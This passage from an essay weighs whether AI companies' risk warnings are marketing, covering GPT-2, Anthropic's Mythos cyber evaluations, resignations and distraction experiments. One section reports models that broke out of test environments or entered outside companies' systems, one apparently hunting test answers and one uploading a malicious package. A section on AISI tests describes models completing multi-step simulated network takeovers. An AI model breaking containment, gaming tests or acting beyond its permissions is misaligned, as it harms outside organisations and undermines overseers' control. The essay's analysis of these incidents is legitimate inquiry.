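The political version of the charge is that companies warn of disaster to shape the rules. If the law requires a £2 million safety audit for each new model, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up with £5 million in the bank may have to give up. O'Sullivan suspects a different aim in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* that calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". In this account, executives present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build a dangerous machine, and so win huge investments, control over the decisions and little regulation.

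These two accounts predict different responses to strict safety laws. Companies should have supported such laws if they wanted to keep out competitors, and opposed them if they wanted to be left alone. The Californian bill SB 1047, proposed in 2024, would have required safety tests and made large developers legally liable for catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped to draft it. Bareis reports that big technology companies lobbied against the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The lobbying counts against the claim that they wanted burdensome rules, at least in this case. It fits O'Sullivan's account better, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies dislike liability.

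For *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) read 31 influential texts about AI, including 13 by enthusiasts and 10 by people who expected catastrophe. They found that the texts tended to treat AI as something that acts by itself and to obscure the people who build it, which leaves voters with less room to decide what should happen. A warning can have this effect even if the person giving it is sincere and correct.

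### Motives and evidence

Turing, Wiener and Good had all published versions of the AI risk argument by 1965, fifty years before OpenAI was founded. Many of the people who make it now have no AI to sell, and some gave up well-paid jobs to make it, as Hinton did in 2023. They may have other motives, such as attention or a grievance against a former employer. O'Sullivan's remark that the "loudest prophets" are those building the systems may be right about who is loudest, but it leaves these people out.

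A motive to exaggerate makes a claim less informative, but it does not make the claim false. A tobacco company's denial that smoking causes cancer was weak evidence, but nobody could have worked out from the company's profits whether smoking was safe.

Blix and Glimmer are among the industry's fiercest critics, and they accuse big technology companies of allying themselves with the far right. But in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they also worry that dismissing talk of doom as advertising is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening.

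A company's warning is more credible when the company gives something up to make it, or when outsiders can test it. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 each announced a model and said it was too risky to release in full. Withholding the full models delayed sales or publicity, and outsiders could eventually examine both claims.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text in a plausible style. OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk, so it withheld the full model and published a version less than a tenth of the size. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right, but many newspapers reported simply that the program was too dangerous to release.

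OpenAI then published larger versions in May and August. Researchers at Cornell University, working with OpenAI, asked people how credible they found the program's articles. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so withholding only the full model prevented very little. In August two recent graduates of Brown University built their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and put it online. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

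Precaution might explain the quiet outcome of the millennium bug, but it is a weak explanation for GPT-2's, because anyone could download the graduates' copy for over two months before OpenAI's own release, and no wave of fake news followed. OpenAI had overestimated what people would do with GPT-2. It was right about the general direction, since machine-written spam and fake articles became common once much better models were available. But most people who remembered the episode remembered a company that had called a harmless program dangerous and then released it anyway.

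### Mythos

Anthropic made a much more specific claim on 7 April 2026, when *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

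Anthropic gave the model to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in free credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic temporarily gave up general sales, but it was also introducing an expensive product to some of the world's richest customers.

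Reactions differed. Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in his blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary. A week after the announcement, Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who had helped to write Britain's national AI review, compared Mythos with GPT-2 in evidence to MPs and said of the companies, "they cry wolf all the time" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). She thought they wanted it "both ways", selling their products while telling people that an existential threat was coming.

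Hall accepted that the decision reflected some real caution, and she still wanted the government to take AI's dangers seriously. She called the situation "a wild west" because companies could release anything they liked, and she wanted Britain to lead in testing AI before release. She thought AI was advancing more slowly than the companies said, which left time to do this.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude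 Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once it was inside the network, and that nobody yet knew whether it could defeat good defences. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, a month later, a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts and finished a second simulation that the first version had been unable to finish.

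People who maintain software were less impressed. The data-transfer tool curl is installed more than twenty billion times, in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report in May of five "confirmed" security flaws in its 176,000 lines of code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he explains that his team accepted one, which was minor. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl already documented and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

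He added that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than anything before them. Other companies' tools had already led to between 200 and 300 corrections in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier mistakes were gone by the time Mythos searched the code. By contrast, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after using Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. That comparison is also imperfect, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

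A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives enough figures to check part of the original claim. Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examined by reviewers | 1,752 | 100% |
| Real flaws | 1,587 | 90.6% |
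| Real and as serious as Mythos had estimated | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Mythos had overrated the severity of more than a third of these flaws, but it still found over a thousand serious ones in widely used software, so the warning was not a false alarm. Repairs were far slower than discovery. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs and that volunteer maintainers were overwhelmed. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

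In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help criminals, so Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them. But withholding them was also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell whether security or convenience mattered more.

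Schneier and AISI were partly judging different skills. Finding a flaw is only the first step of an attack, and Anthropic wrote in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws. AISI's clearest evidence for Mythos concerned the many steps that follow, but Mythos did not keep its lead there. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" AISI's forecast that AI's hacking abilities would double every 4.7 months. This supports Anthropic's warning that other companies would soon have similar models, and undermines the impression that Mythos was unique.

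On 9 June Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, at twice the price of its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had said no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, but it passes risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker one. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it meant to release such models once it had better safeguards, but the short interval still made the warning look like OpenAI's warning about GPT-2.

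Hall's comparison was reasonable on 14 April, when the public had little evidence except Anthropic's word. It has held up less well since, because a government laboratory confirmed the main claim about Mythos, whereas nobody found GPT-2 doing the harm OpenAI had feared. But the tests concerned people using AI to attack computers, not AI escaping human control.

### Models that entered real systems

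Events that summer were closer to what AI risk arguments describe. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

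| Disclosed in 2026 | By | What the models did | How they reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hacked Hugging Face | Broke out of the test environment |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Entered three organisations' systems | A mistake in setting up the test |
| 4 August | AISI | Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online | Testers had given it access |
| 9 September | Anthropic | Entered a fourth outside system | A mistake in setting up the test |

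Anthropic had told the models in its own four cases that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. They were in fact connected, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, as is normal in such tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. One had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, and it hired METR to investigate independently.

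The three July cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic had searched. That rate is a poor guide to how often a model would attack a real system if it had the chance, since many of the runs searched may have had no working connection. It also leaves out the fourth case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's automated search had missed that case, and that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

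According to CNN, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

Much of the press described the incidents as escapes. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, added that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, also wrote that the models "broke out". That phrase fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's, where someone had left the connection open. Willison (2026), who had supported the restrictions on Mythos, wrote that the incidents were "turning into something of a pattern".

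If a company's silence, warnings and confessions all count as marketing, the accusation no longer depends on anything the company does. A determined cynic could still treat even these admissions as advertising, because a model that hacks three companies is evidently powerful, but the disclosures also carried obvious risks, including possible lawsuits and stricter rules. As after Jesse Gelsinger's death, people found older cases only once a public failure had made them look. The earliest of Anthropic's dated from April.

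The incidents show that capable models can pursue an assigned task into places where nobody wanted them to go, much as Wiener had feared in 1960, but not that a model wanted power or tried to avoid human control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separately treats the case that AISI reported, because the testers had deliberately allowed Mythos 5 to use the internet, which makes the case harder to blame on a faulty test.

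### Resignations and public opinion

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Bengio then urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

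The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned. The center campaigns on the subject, and people who pay attention to a warning may not agree with it, but the surge is plausible. Bostrom had made nearly all of Coxon's points in 2014. This time, though, an employee had given up his job over the issue, and a summer of incidents had made the danger easier to picture.

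Events may have changed more minds than argument had. Selman's account of AI researchers before 2015 fits this view, and the White House accord followed the incidents within weeks. There is too little polling to tell whether this was true of the public. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, but a single poll cannot show whether opinion changed or separate the effect of the hacking from that of the resignations. Researchers would need to have asked the same people the same questions in June, August and October.

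Events may also persuade people of a narrower claim than the AI risk argument. Someone who reads that Claude entered a company's computers may want better security and give no thought to extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that the public responds more to nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives.

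### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

If people can worry about only so much, talk of extinction might draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake images. Bareis and O'Sullivan both say that it does. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

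*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group read no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

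Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect on their views of immediate harms was much less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
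| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the researchers raised the P values to compensate. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the distraction theory. After this adjustment, it narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

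In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments tested individual readers shortly after they had seen five headlines. They cannot rule out a slower effect from years of coverage. They also do not show what happens in a newsroom with one front page, or in a ministry whose dozen AI specialists can draft only one bill this year. Critics such as O'Sullivan are mostly concerned with institutions like these, where one subject can displace another. To test that claim, researchers would have to follow budgets, staff and laws over several years, and compare governments that took up the extinction argument with others that did not.
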